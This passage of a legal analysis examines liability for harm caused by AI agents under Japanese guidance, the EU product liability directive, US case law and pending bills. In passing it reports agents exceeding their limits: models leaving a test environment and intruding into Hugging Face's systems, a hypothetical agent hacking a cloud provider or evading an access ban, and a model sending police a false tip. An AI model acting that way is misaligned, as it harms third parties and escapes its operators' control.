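The Act handles this better than Krook's summary suggests, because it has separate rules for dangerous species and other animals. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable even if that tiger has never hurt anyone. The keeper of another animal, such as a dog, is liable only if they knew about the characteristic that made the animal likely to cause the harm. Krook combines the two rules by requiring knowledge that the agent belongs to a dangerous kind.

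A legislature that copied the Act would therefore have to decide whether to treat AI agents like tigers or like dogs. The rule for dogs may leave the first victim of an unexpected hack without compensation, while the rule for tigers could make someone who asks an agent to order groceries pay for a serious break-in that they had no means of predicting. The law could apply the stricter rule only to the most capable models or to those with their safeguards turned off. That limit would cover OpenAI's test more easily than an ordinary grocery order.

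The analogy also fits poorly with Krook's main subject, crime. The Animals Act makes keepers pay compensation for what an animal does, without making them guilty of it. Treating a user as a criminal for an agent's unexpected fraud would be far harsher than making the user pay for the damage, and it would punish someone who had intended nothing unlawful.

It is also unclear whether the user is the keeper. Under the Act, the keeper is mainly whoever owns the animal or has it in their possession. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer and gives it the freedom to act might fit that description. But a customer who uses an agent through a company's website does not own the software and can't inspect it or repair its safeguards. The company can do both and can also shut the agent down, so Weil's choice of the developer seems more natural for such agents.

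## What care do developers, deployers and users owe when they are not the actor?

A party may have to pay for harm even if someone else committed the harmful act. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry gives a 2001 example in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, published on 9 April 2026. A company had leased out karaoke machines without checking that its customers had copyright licences or had applied for them. Japan's Supreme Court found this careless and held the company jointly liable for its customers' infringements, without having to treat the company as the performer.

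That was a negligence claim. Product liability can also apply to someone who is not the actor, because it makes a manufacturer pay for harm that its defective product causes. In Japan and the European Union, the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

In the case of Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud provider to book her a class, the provider could sue the agent's developer for negligence even if a court found that no person had committed the hacking. The provider would have to show what the developer should have done differently.

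### The Japanese ministry's two classes of AI

The guidance explains how existing tort law might apply when AI harms a third party, but it does not bind the courts. A study group of legal and technical experts worked through seven hypothetical cases for the guidance. Unlike the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on copyright, it covers damages claims generally.

Under the Japanese Civil Code, people are negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it. Courts have usually applied this test to a person's decision or action. Since AI may leave no such decision to examine, METI distinguishes two classes by how a business uses the AI:

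- **Assistance-type AI** supports a person who makes the final decision or takes the final action. Most current AI seems to belong here.
- **Reliance-type AI** replaces some or all of a person's judgment or action, and the business relies on its output.

A business that uses assistance-type AI owes the same care as it would without AI. In one of the cases, route-planning software sends a large delivery vehicle down a narrow road. The driver hesitates but carries on because the schedule is tight, and the vehicle runs off the road. The driver is probably negligent because, unlike the software, the driver could judge the condition of the road. If so, the employer is liable too.

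The developer of assistance-type AI is rarely liable to third parties, because the user should catch the AI's mistakes. The developer must explain how to use the AI, its limits and its important risks. It may also have to build in safeguards if users cannot easily foresee a risk or control the output. METI cites a 2018 case in which a car was scratched on an overgrown road while its driver followed a navigation system. The Fukushima District Court found the system's manufacturers not liable, because the driver was best placed to judge whether the road was safe.

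For reliance-type AI, the study group borrowed an approach from cases about cash machines. No bank clerk checks each withdrawal. In rulings from 1993 and 2003 on withdrawals by people who had no right to the money, the Supreme Court therefore considered how securely the bank had set up and managed the system. AI belongs in this class only if its supplier intends it to replace human judgment and it meets two conditions:

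- **Necessity.** Leaving the decision to AI brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person involved. For example, there may be too much work for people to do, or they may be unable to do it in time.
- **Accuracy and safety.** The AI works at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same job, or keeps the risk of harm adequately under control by comparison. Meeting industry safety standards helps to show this. A business can also reach the required level by adding human checks where the AI is weak.

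The user of reliance-type AI must build a sound process around the AI and run it carefully, for instance by checking whether an update has made the AI less accurate, but does not have to check and correct every output. The developer owes a higher duty because a bad output may cause harm directly. The developer must make the AI as accurate and safe as reasonably feasible and tell the user where people should stay involved.

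A business can support its defence by following the Japanese government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, but neither compliance nor non-compliance proves whether it was negligent.

### An advertisement with a famous face

METI treats an image generator as assistance-type AI because a person needs to check whether its pictures infringe anyone's rights. In its example, an employee of a clothing company uses generated pictures in online advertisements, and one of them closely resembles a nationally famous entertainer. Japanese law gives celebrities a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their likeness. The guidance considers three versions of the case.

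In the first version, the employee does not notice the resemblance and has not put any names in the prompts. The clothing company is still likely to be liable, because it used the picture in its main advertisement and a simple check would have revealed the resemblance. The developer is unlikely to be liable, because the cases in which courts have held people liable for aiding an infringement have mostly involved deliberate infringers.

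In the second version, the employee notices the resemblance and uses the picture for that reason. The clothing company infringes intentionally, so the developer might be liable for aiding it. The important considerations are how likely and serious such infringements are, and whether the developer could have recognised that they were happening.

This developer is probably not liable. Image generators have many lawful uses, whereas leasing a karaoke machine to an unlicensed business will very probably lead to infringement. The developer had trained its model on about a billion images, taken steps to stop the model from reproducing them, and received no reports of pictures resembling the entertainer. It would be more likely to be liable if certain prompts reliably produced the entertainer's face, or if it had kept offering the same service after the entertainer complained.

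In the third version, the developer trains the model on photographs labelled with celebrities' names and sells it as a tool for making pictures of them. *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026) explains that supplying such a tool may itself infringe the right of publicity. The developer would then be directly liable because of how it designed and advertised the product.

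The first version would be harder if the entertainer were known only in one region. METI accepts that a business can't compare every picture with everyone who might have rights in it, so the clothing company might not be negligent. If the developer had also taken sensible precautions, the entertainer might get no compensation from either company.

### A blade in a bag

In another case, a company inspects bags for their manufacturer, using X-rays and image-recognition AI. Under specified conditions, the AI detects about 98% of foreign objects at least 1 mm long and refers uncertain images to a person. The process is more accurate than inspection by people alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious mistake, the AI misses a 2 cm blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

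METI thinks this AI very likely belongs in the reliance class. It handles a large volume of work quickly, which satisfies the necessity condition. For accuracy, the guidance refers to a 2014 Tokyo District Court case about people who checked bags by X-ray. They had to be as accurate as a person of average attentiveness, who would typically find most of the detectable foreign objects, but they did not have to find every one.

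The inspection company is therefore not negligent merely because the AI missed the blade. A court would consider whether the company had sent the right images for human review, used experienced reviewers and checked whether the AI was getting worse. The developer should have reduced the risk of misses as far as it could and explained when human review was needed. If the AI met the human standard and the terms of the contract, the developer is unlikely to be liable to the customer.

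The customer can still claim from the bag's manufacturer. A bag with a blade in it is a defective product, so the manufacturer is liable under the Product Liability Act even if it was careful. But the Act covers only movable physical things, including those that contain software, not software alone. If an agent that existed only as software injured someone, the victim might have no manufacturer to sue and would have to prove that someone had been negligent.

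### Why an AI agent may belong in either class

The guidance discusses AI agents only in a supplementary case about customer support. A company that sells online courses uses an agent that can consult its internal records and the internet. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers one of the courses. The company's records show that it does not, but the agent relies on information from the internet, tells the customer that the course is covered and recommends it. The customer enrols and then learns that the subsidy does not cover the course.

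The agent might be reliance-type AI, because it answers far more questions than staff could and works at night and on holidays, though its accuracy is more doubtful. A subsidy can be an important reason for buying a course, and Japanese courts readily expect extra care when a business gives consumers such information, so the company might have needed to pass subsidy questions to a person. The company would be in a better position if it had clearly told customers that the answers came from AI and might be wrong.

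If the agent is not accurate enough to rely on, it is assistance-type AI, and the company should have had staff checking important answers. The company could then be liable for an employee's carelessness or for providing too few staff. It may lose whichever class the agent falls into. Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot's advice on bereavement fares, and that decision did not depend on classifying the chatbot in this way.

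The choice of class could matter more in a dispute between a deployer and a developer. After an accident, the deployer would usually want the court to place the agent in the reliance class, because the deployer would then have had no duty to check each output. The developer would prefer the assistance class, where a clear explanation is often enough. Their contract can show how they meant to use the agent, but not that the agent was accurate enough to replace a person.

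An agent may also be more reliable than a person at one step, such as comparing prices, but much less reliable at another, such as deciding whether a contract is safe to sign. It therefore seems better to classify each step separately. Asking a person to approve the risky steps would move them towards the assistance class.

Some precautions make sense in either class. In METI's example, a warehouse robot's diagnostic AI wrongly advises a worker to disable a battery safeguard, which causes a fire. The manual should explain whether staff may rely on the AI or must check its advice. Even with a clear manual, the robot may be defective if nothing prevents staff from disabling the safeguard. An agent's developer could similarly limit what the agent can do without permission, however reliable it seems.

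METI notes that experts are still debating how to assess and manage the risks of agents. The study group did not consider open-source AI or cases where the developer, provider and business user are three separate companies, though many agents involve one or both. The guidance focuses on businesses, so it offers little help on what care a private user such as Alice owes. Shirane and Yasuda expect that responsibility for agents will have to depend on the particular technology and use.

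### The revised European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) make clear that this includes software used through the cloud and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

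The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. It is less clear how a court would treat a chatbot's dangerous advice, which is information but may also result from a fault in the software. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

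Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses of the product, including some kinds of misuse, and any ability it has to keep learning. Under the law's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The fact that nobody told an agent to take a dangerous step would therefore be a weak defence. Warnings also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, whereas in Japan the developer of assistance-type AI can often protect itself by explaining the risks.

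**Who can be sued.** The victim can claim from several businesses:

- the manufacturer, including a business that puts its own name on the product
- the manufacturer of a defective component, if the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to this
- for products from outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or a company that handles storage and delivery if there is neither
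- anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it
- a distributor that fails to identify a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

In version D of the 400 reports example, a business offers another company's agent under its own name, so it would count as a manufacturer. The company that trained the underlying model might be liable as a component manufacturer. A user who only gives the agent an instruction is not on the list. If the user's careless instruction contributed to a stranger's injury, the manufacturer would still owe the stranger full compensation.

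A software manufacturer that can still supply updates after the sale cannot escape liability by showing that a later update caused the defect, or that the product became unsafe because it lacked a necessary update. If an update substantially modifies an older agent, the agent counts as newly supplied at that time, which may bring it under the new rules.

Only human beings, and people claiming on their behalf or in their place, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the victim used exclusively for work, and any data that the victim used for work. If an agent permanently deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could therefore have a claim, but there may be no financial loss to compensate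 if the owner has a free backup.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves qualify for compensation under the directive. This excludes most of the harm that agents have caused in the disputes so far. Hugging Face could not claim for the intrusion into its systems because it is a company. The sponsorship that an agent arranged for Sebastian Heyneman at Davos caused a purely financial loss. These victims may still have claims for negligence or breach of contract, which the directive leaves intact.

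**National laws.** By August 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had transposed the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament held the first reading of a bill on 4 March, and the government planned for the law to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). If a country misses the deadline for transposing the directive, a victim generally can't enforce it directly against a private company there.

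National rules will also differ. The directive normally lets manufacturers avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The defence could be important for AI because developers may argue that no known test would have revealed a particular behaviour.

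### Product claims in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law. In a design-defect claim, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the victim argues that the manufacturer should have given a reasonable warning that would have prevented the harm. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product for these claims.

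The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged, among other things, that the app did not properly check users' ages and that its designers had made the chatbots seem too human.

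In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including those for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

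*Garcia* concerned a chatbot, but its distinction between design and ideas may also help people harmed by agents, because an agent that deletes files or makes a payment does more than express an idea. The victim could argue that a reasonable design would have required approval before either step, or limited how much the agent could spend. California's AB 316 would also prevent the defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

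A failure-to-warn claim is weaker when the victim is someone other than the user. The developer would normally warn the user, so the victim has to show that the user would have read the warning and acted differently. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss, which would be another difficulty for Heyneman.

Amazon could still try a tort claim against Perplexity, since the Ninth Circuit left that open. Amazon would need to prove both a recognised kind of harm and a fault in Perplexity's conduct or design.

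### What a claimant must prove

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence in Japan** | The defendant could have foreseen the damage, failed to take reasonable care and so harmed a protected interest | The AI made a rare mistake within a sound process |
| **Product liability in Japan** | A defect in a physical product harmed someone's life, body or property | The harm came from software alone, or nobody can tell whether the product behaved abnormally |
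| **EU directive** | The product was defective and caused a loss that the directive covers | The victim is a company, or the loss is purely financial |
| **Negligence in the United States** | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, and a breach of it caused the harm | The court finds no duty to protect a stranger from financial loss |
| **Design defect in the United States** | In most states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and prevented the harm | The claimant cannot show that the safer design would have stopped this particular step |
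| **Failure to warn in the United States** | A reasonable warning would have prevented the harm | The user would probably have ignored the warning |

Most of these claims depend on evidence that the developer or deployer holds, such as test results and logs. A Japanese court can order a company to produce documents, but the company may object that they contain trade secrets. If the company is a party to the case and disobeys the order, the court may accept what the claimant alleges about the documents.

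Japanese courts have sometimes presumed negligence or a defect to help victims. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that a doctor is presumed negligent if he ignores a medicine's printed precautions without good reason and an accident follows. METI thinks courts could take a similar approach to AI only in exceptional cases. For physical products, some courts have accepted that a victim need only prove that the product was used normally and that something abnormal and harmful then happened. Abnormality is harder to prove with a robot whose behaviour varies, because a dangerous movement may be part of its intended design.

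The European Union gives victims more help. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while taking steps to protect trade secrets. The court may also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
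- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include a legal requirement to keep logs
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the case because the technology is complex, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

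American claimants can usually demand documents and question witnesses before trial, but they may still need costly experts to show that a safer design was feasible.

Even good evidence may not show that better AI would have prevented the injury. METI imagines an inspection company that should have used AI with 90% accuracy but used AI with 70%. If these figures are the share of blades each system detects, and the better system finds every blade the worse one does, then out of 100 blades the worse system misses 30, and the better one would have found 20 of those. The better system would therefore have had a two-thirds chance of preventing an injury caused by a blade the worse system missed.

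An American court generally requires the claimant to show that a fact is more likely true than not, so a two-thirds probability could be enough if the court accepted the statistics. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", so the claim might fail without other evidence. In some cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, Japanese courts reduced the compensation in proportion to the probability instead of rejecting the claim. Under that approach, the customer in the inspection example would receive two-thirds of the damages, but METI expects it to have only limited use for AI.

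## Which laws and bills name the party who must answer for an agent?

A legislature can spare courts much of the work of fitting AI agents into older rules by specifying who must pay for the harm agents cause. California's existing law on harm caused by AI does not specify who must pay, but several bills in Congress would.

### California removes an excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the bill, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI is broad enough to cover chatbots and agents as well as much simpler software.

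The three verbs cover almost everyone in the chain. "Developed" applies to developers, "modified" to businesses that adapt the AI, and "used" to both deployers and private users, with no exception for consumers.

The law is mainly a precaution. In June 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) noted that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. It gave the example of Air Canada, which failed when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

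Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senate amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Under the final text, a defendant can still raise any other defence and offer evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, or on whether another "person or entity" was at fault.

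Suppose the cloud provider sued both Alice and her agent's developer for negligence in California after the agent hacked its servers. Neither could use the defense that the agent acted on its own. The developer could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the hack, or that Alice had given the agent too much freedom. Alice could argue that she had told the agent to check with her before any high-impact action. If the court decided that both had been careful, the provider would recover nothing.

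Under AB 316, a developer can't defend itself by arguing only that the agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The second argument was always the stronger one in a negligence case. AB 316 may make more difference when a court divides the blame. An agent is probably not a "person or entity", so a defendant should not be able to assign part of the fault to the software and reduce the victim's damages by that share.

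The bill does not ensure that a legal entity is held to account if AI breaks the law, although its author said it would. CITED, a technology policy group that supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a victim's case any easier to prove. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The prohibition also applies only to civil claims, so prosecutors can't use it to make up for missing intent when they consider charging a company over an agent's intrusion.

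### A federal bill on hacking by agents

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. According to their release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill's purpose is to make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it.

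The bill would amend the CFAA, the anti-hacking law that is so hard to apply when no human intended the intrusion. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out a separate standard for each party:

- **Operators** would face criminal and civil liability if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face the same liability if they fail to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and know, or should know, that their agent is able to hack.

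The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general could prosecute either. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the two standards could have given different results. As the operator, it could have said that it did not know its models would leave the test environment, but as the developer it knew that they could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A court would have had to decide whether a closed environment with one restricted link to the outside was a reasonable safeguard.

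This would largely fill the gap that former prosecutors identified, at least for developers. But a developer could commit a crime by being careless about what its product might do, and criminal law usually requires a guiltier state of mind. Imprisoning an executive for something they should have known is much harder to justify than awarding damages for the same reason.

It is unclear whether an "operator" is the business that runs the agent, the person who instructs it, or both. Alice probably wouldn't be liable either way, since she didn't know her agent would hack anything. The bill also wouldn't help victims of other harms, such as an unwanted contract or a false accusation.

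### A developer that pays even if it was careful

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October of what Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

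This is strict liability, and it would help in the case that troubled IMDA's working group, where Alice's agent hacked the server even though everyone may have been careful. The cloud provider could claim from the developer without having to show what the developer should have done differently. The developer would be much like an employer whose employee commits a wrong at work.

Any law of this kind, however, needs to limit which losses people can claim for. If an agent finds its user a cheaper supplier, the old supplier loses money, but few people would say it should have a claim. A legislature could limit claims to acts that would be unlawful if a person did them. It would also have to decide which company is "the developer" when one trained the model, another supplied the tools and a third assembled the agent.

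### Ranking the defendants

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compared AI to a faulty toy car, whose manufacturer has to answer to the parents if their child is hurt (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

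The AI LEAD Act would hold the developer liable first. Claims against the developer could include defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer would become liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. Barnes & Thornburg note that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could all sue in federal court.

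With this ranking, a victim would not have to work out the whole supply chain before suing. It resembles the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which an importer can be liable for a product whose manufacturer is outside the EU. But a deployer can make bad choices without modifying or misusing the software. For example, a business might use an agent as intended and still give it far more access to customers' accounts than it needs.

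The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would cover such a business more easily. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers and deployers would both owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm.

| Law or bill | Who would answer | For what | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB 316** (California) | Whoever is liable under existing law | Any harm, in a civil claim | Unchanged, but nobody can blame the AI's autonomy | In force since 1 January 2026 |
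| **AI Agent Accountability Act** | Operators and developers | Hacking by agents | Knowledge for operators. Reasonable safeguards for developers that knew or should have known of the agent's hacking ability | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | Harm their agents cause to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse the system | Harm caused by AI systems | Product liability | Introduced in September 2025 |
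| **Trump America AI Act** | Developers and deployers | Foreseeable harm | Duty of care | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which he cited in support of the bill (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). The bill is mostly about access to large online platforms. It would let people designate software agents to deal with those platforms "on their behalf – and in their best interests", for example when shopping (DLA Piper (2026)).

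That wording is close to agency law, and it fits the Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one who visits Amazon. The bill also places duties on companies that provide agents. A statute can treat the visit as the user's and still hold the company responsible for the agent's behavior during it.

### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

The White House and much of Hawley's own party disagree with his call for new AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. President Trump has rejected new safeguards but has said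 that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

Bessent's two positions are hard to reconcile. Current American law usually makes creators pay only if they were careless or their product was defective. The rule Bessent described to Congress is much closer to Trahan's draft than to current law.

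On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that make AI models that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. The task force did not mention users. It threatened unspecified consequences, but its statement can't create a legal duty by itself. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego had complained that companies had no obligation to report rogue models.

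The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that is more protective of developers. Under it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The framework is compatible with Bessent's statement if "misuse" means harm that a user ordered and the developer answers for what the agent does unasked. But nobody in the administration seems to have made that distinction. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

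### The case for naming the developer

Supporters of developer liability rely heavily on an argument about incentives. As Axios points out, a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it may be the only party that can test it thoroughly.

Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability concerns the risks that remain even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to wild animals and to blasting with dynamite. American law makes people pay for injuries from dynamite or a pet tiger even if they took reasonable precautions, because such activities are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. In October 2026, Weil proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI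 Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

The comparison with dynamite works well for a model that can break into other companies' servers. It is less persuasive for an agent that compares train fares, and such agents are now fairly common. Strict liability for every agent would therefore need a different justification, perhaps the one for holding employers liable for what their employees do.

The difficulty of proof is another reason to hold the developer liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill that would make those who develop and release the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and training. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller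 businesses, which can do little to test or repair the model. Its second model bill, on product liability, responds to the uncertainty over whether AI models count as products. There the institute again stresses that only developers control the training data and safety mechanisms.

### The case for naming those who use agents

The opposing argument is that the person using the AI often knows much more about the situation. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a bill to limit developers' civil liability when trained professionals use their tools. Her office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk", according to NBC News. The bill would not have protected developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

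This rule is reasonable for a doctor who reads an AI system's suggestion and then decides on the treatment, because the doctor knows the patient and has a chance to catch a mistake. An agent often removes that chance by acting before anyone has checked its decision. Lummis's bill also left out self-driving vehicles, where there may be no professional to review the software's decisions before they cause harm. Many agents are more like those vehicles than like a diagnostic tool.

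Others worry that liability rules would harm the industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, defended a federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly because differing state liability rules would hurt innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI were still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

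Frazier's point about small developers is a good reason to limit strict liability to certain companies, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does, but a weaker reason to make users pay instead, since many users are even smaller. However, under a size limit, someone injured by a small company's agent would have to prove fault, even though someone injured in the same way by a large company's agent would not.

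In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. If it isn't, someone has to bear the remaining losses, and there are practical reasons to start with the developer. The developer can spread the cost across its customers by raising prices, whereas a single break-in could ruin a user like Alice. Users would still pay part of the cost through those higher prices.

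The weakness of this arrangement is that careful and careless users might pay the same price. A statute could address this by letting the developer recover money from a user who ignored a warning or removed a spending limit. The developer would pay the victim first, then resolve any dispute over the user's conduct with the user, with whom it has a contract.

A user who deliberately orders a hack should be liable under almost any of these approaches. It is harder to draft a statute that covers a lawful instruction likely to lead an agent to break a rule, such as an order to collect a year of reports from a site that bans automated access. If the agent gets round the ban, the developer will call it misuse by the user, and the user will say that the agent chose the method. A statute that exempts developers from liability for misuse would have to specify whether this counts as misuse.

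## How would responsibility be split if control decided who acts?

No court or scholar appears to have applied the karaoke doctrine to an AI agent yet. The closest disputes are the newspapers' lawsuits against Perplexity in Tokyo, which Chambers lists among Japan's notable AI cases of 2025, but they concern an AI search service that allegedly copies articles. Any account of how the Japanese factors would apply to agents is therefore a prediction, not settled law.

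### The Japanese factors applied to an agent

A Japanese court would most easily find management and control if the agent ran in the company's own data centre. The company would then decide which model the agent uses, which websites it can open and when to stop it, while the user would see little more than a text box. This resembles MYUTA, a music storage service whose users started each copy but whose technical conditions were set by the company. If the software and the model run on the user's computer, the company usually has none of these powers after the download. Ownership of the machine matters less, since the customers in *Maneki TV* owned the base stations and the company that looked after them still counted as the transmitter.

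The court would also ask which step was essential. In SOFTIC's translation of *Rokuraku II*, it was "virtually impossible" for users to copy a programme unless the operator fed the broadcast into the recorder. An agent that relies on a remote model depends on the company in a similar way, because the model reads each page and works out what to click. But the user's instruction is necessary too, so necessity alone can't determine who acts. The court would have to decide whether working out the next click is part of visiting a website, or only advice to the person who visits it. The claimant's case would be stronger than one against a developer that trained a model last year and let people download it, because the company, like the operator in *Rokuraku II*, does its part at the time of the request.

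The viewer in *Rokuraku II* chose the exact programme, but the operator could still be the copier. An agent's user often chooses less than that. One user may name a document, another only a website, and another only a result, such as a cheaper supplier. A user who names only the result leaves both the target and the means to the agent, so the user's part is small compared with the company's control. A user who names the target and tells the agent how to get past a barrier plays a much larger part.

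As for profit, Justice Kanetsuki thought customers of the recorder service were paying to record and watch television, not to rent equipment. By the same reasoning, someone who pays a provider for each completed purchase is paying to have purchases made. A flat monthly fee is harder to interpret because it covers both lawful and unlawful tasks. Under Kanetsuki's approach, a court would not need to interpret the fee if the provider's control was clear enough.

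### Why the factors could point to Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser is a hard case because its Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", as the Ninth Circuit put it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The court nevertheless treated the visit to Amazon as the user's because the browser on the user's computer sends the requests.

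A Japanese court could give more weight to the instructions from Perplexity's servers, which the Assistant needs to navigate the shop after the customer asks for a kettle. Perplexity can change how the Assistant does this for every customer at once. It also decided what information the Assistant would give Amazon about itself, which made the agent harder to block. Perplexity therefore appears to set the technical conditions of the visit.

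*File Rogue* is the closest precedent on control. The Tokyo courts treated the service's operator as the infringer even though the music never passed through the operator's server. Perplexity's argument that its servers never contact Amazon's would therefore be much weaker in Japan than it was in the Ninth Circuit.

Two things count against treating Perplexity as the actor. The Tokyo High Court relied heavily on File Rogue being likely to lead to a particular kind of infringement, whereas people use Comet for ordinary browsing and shopping. An Amazon customer can also easily visit Amazon without the Assistant, but the viewers in *Rokuraku II* could hardly have recorded Japanese television from abroad by themselves.

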